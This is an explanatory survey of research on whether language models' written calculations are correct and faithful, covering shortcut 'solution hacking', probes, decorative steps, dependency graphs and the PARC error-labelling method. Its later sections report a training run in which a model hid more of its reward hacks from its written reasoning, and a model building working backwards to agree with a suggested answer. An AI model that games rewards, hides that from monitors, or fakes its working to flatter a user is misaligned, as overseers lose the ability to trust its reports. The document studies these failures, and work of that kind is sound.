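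In most of these cases, a step was wrong or missing. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions in which every calculation can be correct but the model avoids what the problem was meant to test. They call this solution hacking. A solution counts as a hack if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, it replaces the skill being tested with a shortcut that experts wouldn't accept as a way of using that skill. They ask three things about a suspected shortcut:

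- Does it replace a step that the problem is meant to test, rather than a side calculation?
- Does it avoid the skill altogether, or is it just a different way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

In Ren and colleagues' main example, the model must find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, about 200,162, since the primes must lie near that value. It then finds the primes between 200,130 and 200,200 by testing the odd numbers, and multiplies each run of six until a product matches. The answer and the displayed calculations are correct, but they count the solution as a hack because it uses a numerical search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

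Other shortcuts rely on memory. In one physics problem, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck on the derivation, wrote "let's recall known fact", and gave the correct shape with a brief justification. In a chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that it fits, but never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

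Checking each step for errors is a poor way to tell flawed solutions from sound ones when both reach the right answer. When Ren and colleagues tried an automated step checker on such solutions, it flagged 85% of the flawed ones but also 53% of the sound ones.

### How common are the shortcuts?

The researchers had eleven models solve contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which gave 3,528 solutions. They also collected 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% for the contest problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, even though the definition of a hack requires a right answer.

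Part of the increase comes from the choice of models, because only strong ones were tested on the easy problems. Counting only the strongest current version from each family lowers the rates for the harder sets to 16.1% and 26.3%, but the rise from the easy problems is still steep.

To measure how much shortcuts inflate a model's score, Ren and colleagues use derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all problems that a model gets right without a shortcut. Here are five of the models on the contest and Humanity's Last Exam problems:

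| Model | Accuracy | Share of right answers reached by a shortcut | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Across all eleven models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers came from shortcuts. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy when all right answers count, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score higher when shortcuts are excluded.

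These figures depend on majority votes by a panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel doesn't have the reference answer, which is sensible because a right answer easily misleads graders. No model judges its own solutions, and the other two must both agree before a panel member's solution counts as a hack. This makes panel members harder to flag, so Gemini's 8.2% may be too low. The lowest rate for a model outside the panel is Kimi-K3's 11.0%.

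To test the panel, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2%, though the sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It found 61.2% of the shortcuts they had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The study didn't measure how often two experts would agree, so we can't tell how good 75.4% is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Ren and colleagues didn't check whether the judge's verdicts are stable over time.

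At its error rates, the panel would undercount shortcuts if they made up more than about 30% of solutions and overcount them if they made up less. The reported rates are therefore not always lower bounds, although the researchers treat them that way because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. The researchers separately corrected the estimates for three strong models, using an earlier version of the judge, and this raised the estimate in every subject. In mathematics, for example, it rose from 31% to about 37%. The rates do seem to rise with difficulty, but the exact percentages are less certain.

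### Isn't searching a fair way to find a number?

Mathematicians often try candidate answers, and engineers solve equations numerically when that is convenient. It therefore seems odd to call it hacking when a model finds an answer by searching and then checks it.

Ren and colleagues reply that the same technique can be fine in one solution and a hack in another, depending on the role it plays. Testing possible roots of an equation is legitimate if it is an accepted method and the model covers all the possibilities. So is using a numerical calculation to check a result that the model has already derived. In another chemistry problem, a model derived an equation that the metal had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the same equation to rule out the other candidates. The researchers count that solution as clean.

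A model can give the right answer without ruling out the alternatives. One question in the Miracle Steps study asks how many pairs of positive numbers (*a*, *b*) satisfy (1 + 2*a*)(2 + 2*b*)(2*a* + *b*) = 32*ab*. Claude Sonnet 4 found the pair *a* = ½, *b* = 1 by trial, tried some others without success and answered that there is only one. The answer was right, but the trials showed only that there is at least one. Ruling out the rest takes a proof, which can use the rule that two positive numbers always add up to at least twice the square root of their product. Applying this rule to each bracket shows that the left side is never less than 32*ab*, and that the two sides are equal only for that pair.

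A whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. If the six numbers are prime and multiply to the given number, no other answer is possible, so the search proves the answer as firmly as a derivation could. Calling the search a hack is a fair objection if the examiner wanted to test the model's grasp of number theory, but it gives a reader who wants the six primes no reason to doubt them.

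A solution that takes a shortcut can still reach the right number. By the panel's count, Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about 43% of the solutions in which it took a shortcut and 42% of the others, so knowing whether it took one was almost no help in predicting whether its number was right. GPT-4.1 was right in about 7% of its solutions with shortcuts and 14% of those without. A weak model's shortcuts seem to be mostly bad guesses, while a stronger model's often work.

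### What happened when shortcuts were forbidden

Ren and colleagues then told three models not to take shortcuts. They tried four sets of instructions, all of which let the model say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The strictest made it name its method before starting and label each key step as derived or guessed. The mildest still allowed a search where that was the intended method. On 1,008 attempts at hard problems, the results were:

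| Instructions | Accuracy | Solutions with a shortcut | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Mildest | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, but derivation-adjusted accuracy fell by only 3.4. When the models could no longer use a shortcut, they mostly left the problem unsolved instead of finding a proper derivation. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts rather than the skills being tested.

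On the mathematics contest problems, derivation-adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when the instructions required a proof that the answer was the only one possible. The models could evidently derive some answers that they had not derived before. On the physics problems, few right answers had come from shortcuts. There the strictest instructions mainly led the models to decline problems they could have solved, and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

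The ban made a right answer better evidence of skill. The share of right answers that were free of shortcuts rose from 84% under the standard instructions to 94% under the strictest. But the ban hardly made the answers more reliable. Excluding problems the models declined, accuracy was 41.5% under the standard instructions and 43.0% under the strictest.

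## Is the calculation on the page the one the model used?

A reader who has checked every line of answer B in the clinic example can trust its 1,800, even if the model got the number some other way and wrote the lines afterwards. Working is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, which is separate from whether it is correct. Answer D may be faithful, since the model may have used the 52 weeks it wrote down and got the wrong number because of that.

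Whether the model used the calculation it wrote down matters more for predicting its later answers than for judging this one. Suppose a manager checks answer B and then wants the model to do the same calculation for 200 other clinics, with nobody checking. If the model multiplied the figures it wrote down, she has some reason to expect it to multiply the next clinic's figures too. If it recalled the answer, or picked it up from something she had mentioned, the correct lines are much weaker evidence of how it will do with new figures.

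### Interfering with the working

Researchers test this by altering the written working and checking whether the answer changes. Asking the model how it got the number doesn't settle the question, because its reply may not describe the calculation it used.

The simplest test is to change or delete a step. For example, we can cut answer B off after its second line, change the 12,000 in that line to 13,000, and let the model finish. If the model relies on that line, it should take 15% of 13,000 and answer 1,950. If it still answers 1,800, the number came from somewhere else, perhaps a new calculation from the question.

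How the model gets back to 1,800 matters too. It might recover openly, by pointing out that 240 × 50 is 12,000, so the reader can see the correction. Or it might recover silently, leaving the 13,000 uncorrected and giving 1,800 anyway. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of recovery in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. Models of that period recovered more often when the error was obvious and when the context contained more evidence for the right answer. These conditions affected open and silent recoveries differently, so the researchers concluded that the two have different causes. After a silent recovery, the conclusion doesn't follow from the lines above it, as in answer E, though here the number is right.

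Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a small program trained to read a particular value, such as the result of a sum, from the model's internal activity. If a probe can read 1,800 before the model writes its first line, the model may already have had the answer. But a probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers overwrite part of the internal activity with activity from a different problem and see whether the answer changes.

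All of these tests can mislead. If the working contains the same figure three times, changing one copy may have no effect even though the model relies on the figure. The model also didn't write the edited text, and may process it differently from its own.

### Sums the model does as it writes

Some of the best evidence that models use their written sums comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave nine open-weight models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, short chains of single-digit sums. In one type of problem, A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and the question is what A equals. Three solved examples showed the models how to copy the equations, then write B = 5, A = 1 + 5, and A = 6. The models got nearly all the problems right.

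The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at each position in the text and each layer of the model. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its written steps, the best probe identified A only 17.9% of the time and B 50.5% of the time. Once the model was writing the steps, probes identified both every time, and each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

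Some problems included an equation irrelevant to the question. No probe could read the value of that equation's variable more than 44% of the time, before or during the written steps, so the model may not have calculated it at all.

The researchers then took internal activity from a problem whose answer was, for example, 7 and copied it into the model while it was finishing a problem whose answer was 6. The answer could change to 7 when they copied the activity over the written steps, but copying it over the question had little effect. Each line depended mainly on the most recent line that contained what it needed, so A = 1 + 5 depended on B = 5.

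The partly successful probe for B suggests that the model starts computing a sum as easy as 2 + 3 while it processes the question. It doesn't seem to use this early computation much, though. Overwriting that part of the question had almost no effect on the B = 5 that Qwen2.5-7B wrote later, and only a weak effect in the models from other families.

Unlike calculations from a clinic's appointment book, these problems use single digits and follow a layout set by the examples in the prompt. The researchers also kept the written steps fixed during the interventions, so the experiment shows that the answer depends on the steps but not why the model wrote them. Kudo and colleagues leave that question outside their scope. It hardly arises when the steps only copy out and solve the given equations, but in a word problem the model has to choose what to calculate, and something other than the problem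 itself could influence that choice.

### One method in the explanation, another in the model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a case where the calculation a model described was not the one it had used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 + 9 is 15. Combining the results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

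The schoolbook explanation proves that the answer is 95, which is enough for a reader who only wants the sum, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what else the model can add. A person who carries reliably can add numbers of any length, but combining an estimate with a last digit isn't guaranteed to work for all of them. Leading models of 2025 made carrying errors on longer numbers in the tests reported in *AI-rithmetic*.

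The Anthropic team also gave the model a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, and suggested an answer. The model wrote an intermediate value and reached the suggested answer from it, but the trace showed that it had found that value by working backwards from the suggestion. Without a suggestion, the model still wrote a value for the cosine, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation behind it. On a problem with an easy square root, the model did calculate the step it wrote.

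The same thing could happen with the clinic. Suppose the manager tells the model that she got 1,875. Dividing 1,875 by 0.15 gives 12,500, and dividing that by 50 gives 250, so to reach her figure, the first line of the working has to read 48 × 5 = 250. The result is answer C. If a model builds its working this way, it will agree with her figure whatever the figure is, so its agreement is no evidence that she was right. Asking the question without mentioning her answer would be a better check.

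These are case studies of single prompts on a model from 2024, and the researchers traced its computation in a simplified copy. They show that such things happen but not how often.

### Steps that don't move the answer

To measure how common idle steps are, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step of a chain of thought by how much it affects the answer. They alter a step by slightly changing its numbers, stop the model right after it, and prompt for the final result. They then look at how likely the model is to give the answer that its full reasoning leads to. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

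N = P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered), with earlier steps intact

S = P(answer, step intact) − P(answer, step altered), with earlier steps altered

score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

*N* measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier steps are intact, and *S* measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when they are unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering a step lowers the chance of the original answer from 98% to 96% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 10% when they aren't. Then *N* is 0.02, *S* is 0.40 and the score is 0.21. The model does use this step, although it doesn't need it when the earlier steps are intact.

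A step is "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point, averaged over the two conditions. On problems from MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. That may be partly because calculations are so common in maths solutions, so it doesn't follow that a calculation is more likely to be decorative than another kind of step.

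Some of the model's checks of its own work did not affect its answer either. In one test, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place. Sometimes the model used the check to recover the right answer, but other times it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with steps that it does use, they got it to use at most about half of the checks it had ignored. A model's statement that it has verified its result is therefore weak evidence unless the reader can follow the check.

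However, a step with a low score may still be useful, because the score depends on what the model would answer if it stopped right there. Early in a hard problem, the model may be unable to give an answer at that point, whether the step is intact or not, so the step will score close to zero even if every later line builds on it. This may help explain why later steps tended to score higher. Zhao, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some ways a step affects the answer.

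They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and the model kept most of its accuracy when it answered from what was left. But the remaining lines already contained results from the deleted ones. The deleted steps had become redundant by then, but the model may still have needed them to write the rest.

Retraining gives a better answer to that. After training on 300 shortened solutions, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens of reasoning on MATH problems instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. If the training didn't also improve the model in some other way, at least a third of the original text was evidently unnecessary.

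### A sum can be necessary without deciding anything

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of measuring a sentence's importance in 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. There was one right and one wrong chain for each of ten MATH problems, and the chains averaged 144 sentences.

They first forced the model to answer after each sentence, much as Zhao, Sun and colleagues did. In this test, calculations changed the model's answers more than other kinds of sentence did.

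They then let the model carry on reasoning instead of forcing an answer. For each sentence, they restarted the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. They counted only the restarts in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different. This time the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including when the model went back on an earlier idea, and calculations mattered less.

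The two results are consistent if the plan largely determines the calculation. Once the plan is to multiply 240 by 50, the model will write 12,000 in almost every rerun. The answer depends on that product, but the earlier choice of 50 rather than 52 had already determined the result.

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first set out to calculate 5 × 4 = 20. The product is right, but the answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. To get the right answer, the model has to account for that first digit, since checking the multiplication would not reveal the error.

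So the most informative part of the reasoning for a reader may be where the model chooses what to calculate, which a tidy write-up such as answer B leaves out. The sample is small, though. It may also exaggerate the importance of planning, because the researchers picked problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and a change of plan is more likely to change the answer on those than on problems it nearly always gets right.

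### Why the studies disagree

Differences in difficulty explain much of the disagreement. If a problem is easy enough for the model to solve without writing anything down, it can write the steps without needing them. If a step is too hard even with writing, as the large cosine was, the model may make up a value. The steps are most likely to be faithful on problems of medium difficulty, where the model can do each step but can't do all of them at once. Kudo and colleagues' sums were in that range for the models they tested.

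As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Writing out steps more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the eight open models Ariel and colleagues tested, but it added only about six points to Qwen4-Max's score, so Qwen4-Max could have solved most of those problems without them. It may still have used the steps it wrote, but the accuracy figures can't show whether it did.

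The type of task also matters. Kudo and colleagues discuss earlier work by Cox, who could predict a model's answer from its internal activity before the chain of thought began. Prediction worked for questions about sport, which a model can often answer from memory, but worked much less well for a logical puzzle that had to be solved in stages.

Hints make unfaithful working more likely because they give the model another way to get the answer. In a common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and count the chain of thought as unfaithful if the model relies on the hint without mentioning it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues cite several studies in which models did this.

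Differences between models are harder to predict. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6 had more than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Training by reward and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what it puts in its chain of thought. Both abilities make it easier for the written steps to differ from the model's actual calculation, though neither proves that a given chain is unfaithful. Pachocki and colleagues expect chains of thought to become less reliable for monitoring as models get more capable.

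Most of this evidence concerns text that a model writes while working out an answer. A commercial chatbot that reasons out of sight before replying has probably settled on the number before it writes any visible working. The closest case here is Claude's account of 36 + 59, which it gave after the answer and which did not match how it had done the sum. The visible working could still match the hidden reasoning closely, and there may be only one sensible way to write a short calculation like the clinic's. But a study of the hidden reasoning can't establish that the visible working matches it.

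### When training acted on the written reasoning

Training can also make a model's written reasoning differ from its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google examined the effect on reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

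During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the model to mention a smaller share of its hacks.

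The run wasn't about arithmetic, and developers don't train chatbots to hide their calculations. But if a reward depends on how the working looks, as it may when developers train models on people's preferences, training can make the working look better without changing how the model gets its numbers. Models may also differ in how easily they adjust their reasoning on request. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

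### Reading the model instead of the text

Probes can detect errors that the text doesn't show. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had a small model, Gemma 2 2B, add three-digit numbers and recorded its internal activity at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. They trained one set of probes to read the first digit the model was about to write and another to read the first digit of the correct answer. Both sets were about 90% accurate or better, even though the model got half of the sums in the sample wrong. Some information about the right answer was therefore often present while the model was writing the wrong one. Kudo and colleagues also found that the correct value had been readable earlier in a few of Llama3.2-3B's mistakes.

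A probe might learn to add the two numbers itself instead of reading a result the model had computed. The researchers tested this at an early layer, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have produced the correct answer there too, but they could read it reliably only in much later layers. The researchers think the model holds partial, noisy information about the result and sometimes fails to turn it into the right digit.

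When the two readings disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Detectors based on this were right more than 90% of the time on plain sums. They were right 80% to 90% of the time on GSM8K word problems that needed only addition, with each step laid out as an equation. One detector, trained only on plain sums, flagged 200 word-problem steps, and 178 of them were wrong. About half the steps in that sample contained errors, so for a model that rarely makes errors, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

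When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the errors, or about 21 of the 178. For plain addition, the probe is mainly of scientific interest, because a calculator would have found and corrected every error. It would be more useful for steps that a calculator can't check, but this study covered only addition and a little subtraction.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect faulty steps from the pattern of the computation behind them. Their method has four stages:

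1. They replace part of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a substitute that imitates it using a small number of active features, which are easier to interpret.
2. For each written step, they trace back from the model's output to the features and words that influenced it most, and draw these as a graph.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.
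4. A classifier, trained on steps already marked right or wrong, uses those numbers to predict whether a new step is right.

Most points in this graph are parts of the model, unlike the points in a dependency graph, which are the written steps.

To compare methods, the researchers measured how often each one ranked a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%.

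| Task | Best rival method | Computational graph | Right steps flagged when the graph method catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% |

On the arithmetic task, when set to catch 95% of wrong steps, the method passes about 63% of right steps and 5% of wrong ones. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a step is right by about 12.6. On GSM8K, the method wrongly flags four out of five correct steps, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 4.

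The rival methods used either the model's output probabilities or simpler measures of its internal activity. None involved rereading the step and redoing the sum, as an automated grader can, so the results don't show that using a computational graph works better than careful reading. The researchers themselves relied on reading to get the ground-truth labels for GSM8K. A larger model judged each step from the text, and people reviewed a substantial part of its work.

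The graph can help explain why a step failed, which the text often can't. The patterns that went with errors differed between kinds of task, and the researchers corrected some faulty steps by adjusting a single feature inside the model. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues say the method takes too much computing power for everyday checking. It also needs full access to the model, so users of commercial chatbots can't run it and have to judge the number from the working on the page.

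## How can a dependency graph test whether a calculation leads to the conclusion?

A reader can test the written working without access to the model, for example by drawing it as a dependency graph. This diagram has a point for each step and arrows leading to it from its premises, which are the given facts or earlier steps it needs. As in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the graph describes what the model wrote, not its hidden reasoning.

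To draw and check a graph:

1. Split the answer into steps, each a single statement or calculation.
2. Name the premises that each step needs.
3. Draw an arrow from each premise to the step.
4. Check each step against its premises alone, assuming that they are true.
5. Check the starting facts, which have no arrows coming in, against the question.
6. Go to the final answer and follow the arrows backwards until every route ends at a starting fact.

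The calculation leads to the conclusion if all the routes end at facts that fit the question and every step along them follows from its premises. Here is answer B from the clinic example:

```
48 a day ----+
             +--> 240 a week ----+
5 days ------+                   +--> 12,000 a year ----+
50 weeks ------------------------+                      +--> 1,800 missed
15% missed ---------------------------------------------+
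```

B passes the test because its four starting facts are all in the question, each calculation needs two premises and follows from them, and tracing the graph back from 1,800 reaches all four facts.

Whoever splits the answer into steps has to copy them exactly, including any mistakes. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) has a language model extract the graph and instructs it not to solve the question again or correct the text. If a model corrected the 250 in answer C's 48 × 5 = 250 to 240, it would erase the error that the graph is meant to help find.

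The arrows should show only direct dependencies. The 1,800 depends on the 240, but only through the 12,000, so no arrow joins them. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) gives its model the same rule. It also has the model rate its confidence in each arrow from 0 to 1 and leave out any rated below 0.3, because a text often implies, without stating, that one step uses another.

### When the graph is a tree

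B's graph is a tree because each fact and result is used in only one later step, so exactly one route leads from any point to the final answer.

Many ordinary problems don't produce a tree. In an example from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, a shop buys 4,000 gallons of milk at $3.50 a gallon, finds that two fifths of it has expired, and returns that part for a refund. The solution works out the total cost, $14,000. It then gives two fifths of 4,000 as 800 gallons and multiplies by $3.50 to get a refund of $2,800. The price and the quantity each feed two steps, so the graph isn't a tree. (The $14,000 is an off-path step, since nothing uses it.)

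Two fifths of 4,000 is 1,600, not 800, so the refund should be $5,600. To correct the answer, a reader has to redo only the step that uses the 800. If the solution had started from the wrong price, the reader would have to redo both steps that use the price. In a tree, an error can affect only the steps on its single route to the answer, but in other graphs it can spread along several routes, and the reader has to follow all of them.

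### The other clinic answers as graphs

Answer C has the same graph as B but different numbers. Its first step fails, because 48 × 5 isn't 250. The next two steps follow from their premises, since 250 a week for 50 weeks is 12,500, and 15% of that is 1,875. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) call a mistake in the step itself a native error, and a valid step that rests on a wrong premise an accumulation error. C has one native error and two accumulation errors, so only the first step needs repair, after which the reader can recalculate the rest.

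The shape of C's graph can't show any of this. *DAG-Math* (2025) studies only the structure of solutions. It assumes that every step is correct and leaves other tools to check the steps.

In answer D, every route from the final answer leads back to a starting fact, and each step follows from its premises. The answer's use of 52 weeks is a scoping error, which only the check of the starting facts exposes. That check has to compare the facts with the question, not with general knowledge, because a year does have 52 weeks.

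The last step of Answer E is wrong. The word "So" suggests an arrow from 12,000 to 2,400, but 2,400 doesn't follow from 12,000 and the 15% in the question. The graph also has no arrow leading from the 15%.

Answer F has native errors in its first two steps, since 48 × 5 isn't 250 and 250 × 50 isn't 12,000. Its last step is valid but depends on a failed step, so it counts as an accumulation error, even though 12,000 is the true yearly figure and 1,800 is the right answer. The graph correctly shows that F's working doesn't establish the 1,800.

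Answer A is a single point with no arrows. With nothing to draw, the test can neither pass nor fail it.

| Answer | First calculation | Second calculation | Final answer | Starting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | valid | valid | valid | fit the question |
| C | native error | accumulation error | accumulation error | fit the question |
| D | valid | valid | valid | 52 weeks doesn't fit |
| E | valid | valid | doesn't follow | fit, but 15% is unused |
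| F | native error | native error | accumulation error | fit the question |

### Finding the premises

The premises in the clinic example are obvious, but a step in a longer solution may rely on something from twenty lines earlier. Mukherjee and colleagues use a language model to find the premises each step needs. They call the original steps, each with a list of its premises, a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC.

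Their definition has two conditions. Let *s* be a step, *P* its set of premises, and *F* a function that equals 1 if the step can be verified from the premises given and 0 otherwise.

- Verifiability: *F*(*s* | *P*) = 1. The premises are enough to check the step.
- Minimality: *F*(*s* | *P* without *p*) = 0 for every premise *p* in *P*. Without any one of them, the step can no longer be checked.

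For the last step of B, *P* contains the 12,000 appointments and the 15%. Nobody can verify the 1,800 without both. If *P* also included the 240, the step would still be verifiable, but *P* would no longer be minimal because the check doesn't require the 240. In practice, PARC treats the whole question as one starting point, "step 0", which also covers general rules of mathematics.

The researchers tried two ways of finding premises. In the aggregative approach, the model is given the question, all the steps so far and the next step, and lists all of that step's premises at once. In the dyadic approach, it is given one earlier step at a time and decides whether the new step relies on it. A ten-step solution takes ten queries with the aggregative approach and 45 with the dyadic approach, one for each pair of steps.

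The dyadic approach's extra work didn't improve the results overall. On GSM8K solutions with right answers, GPT-4o found 99.0% of the true premises with the dyadic approach and 93.7% with the aggregative one. But the dyadic approach often included indirect premises, such as the 240 for the last step of B, so only 75.3% of the premises it proposed were genuine, compared with 89.4% for the aggregative approach. On solutions with planted errors, it also missed more of the true premises than the aggregative approach did.

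Recall, the share of true premises that the model finds, matters most because a missing premise can make a sound step look unsupported, while an extra one only gives the checker more to read. With the aggregative approach, recall was above 96% for Llama 3.1 70B on all four sets of problems. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B were above 90% on three sets and just below 90% on the competition problems from MATH. Recall for Qwen 2.5 7B was between 60% and 73%.

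The model can also name its premises as it writes the solution. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presented a format for this, called Natural Program, two years before PARC. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question, then numbers each step and cites the facts and earlier steps that the step uses. For B, the last step might read "#7 (by #4 #6)", where #4 is the 15% and #6 is the 12,000.

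This saves someone else from reconstructing the arrows, but the citations can be wrong. In one problem from Ling and colleagues' study, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly subtracted 0.35 from 0.81 to get 0.46, but cited only the fact about April, so the checker rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as a success because the cited premise doesn't support the step, but it is a false alarm for a reader who wants to know how much it rained. They found that discarding solutions that failed the check slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers, partly because some of those solutions had correct answers.

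PARC works on solutions in any format, so it is more useful for answers that already exist. When the dependencies in a text are unclear, *NCV* (2025) treats the steps as a single chain instead of looking for exact premises, so each step depends on the question and everything verified before it.

### Separating an error from its consequences

Once PARC has the premises, a language model checks each step on its own for a wrong calculation. It then checks whether the step follows from its premises, assuming they are correct. A step that fails either check has a native error. A program then searches the graph for steps that passed both checks but have a faulty premise, and labels these accumulation errors.

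The question is always among the premises, so the second check also covers the starting facts. Answer D calculates 240 × 52, but the question gives 50 weeks. PARC should therefore label that step a native error and the last step an accumulation error. In a graph that shows the 52 as a separate fact, the error is in that fact instead.

Both checks are necessary, as another of Fang and colleagues' examples shows. Finley starts a race in first place, falls back 5 places, moves ahead 2, falls behind 3 and moves ahead 1. The solution correctly puts her in 6th place after the first change, but then it writes "6th + 2 = 8th", although moving ahead 2 places should bring her to 4th. The next line says "8th − 3 = 11th". That equation is false, but a runner in 8th who falls behind 3 places is in 11th. Checking only the arithmetic would miss the line that puts Finley in the wrong place and flag the one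 that moves her correctly from there. The solution ends with her in 12th place, but she finished 6th.

To measure how well PARC works, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. It has 607 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections, all written by the small model Llama 3.1 8B or adapted from its work:

- 203 have right answers;
- 214 have wrong answers;
- 190 began with right answers, but GPT-4o introduced an error and changed the later steps to match.

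OpenAI's o1-preview model labelled the premises and errors in every solution. Two of the researchers then checked 71 samples by hand, about a tenth of the data, and found problems with the premise labels in 4 and the error labels in 5. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with o1-preview's labels, which seem to have been right most of the time.

Of the 1,505 faulty steps in PERL, 741 are accumulation errors. About half of the faulty steps, in other words, were valid in themselves. The table shows how well GPT-4o classified the steps in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, first when it had all the earlier text and then when it had only the premises it had identified:

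| Type of step | With all earlier text | With premises only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Native error | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The large gain on accumulation errors comes partly from how PARC assigns the label. When GPT-4o was given all the earlier text, it had to choose a single label for each step, and it could easily label a valid step with a bad premise "correct". With PARC, the model judges only the step itself, and a program determines whether the step depends on a bad premise. GPT-4o's accuracy on native errors rose by only 7 points, which better indicates how much PARC improved its error detection.

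The program also depends on the model finding the original mistake. If the model marks 48 × 5 = 250 in answer C as correct, the program finds no faulty premise behind the later steps, and all three steps pass.

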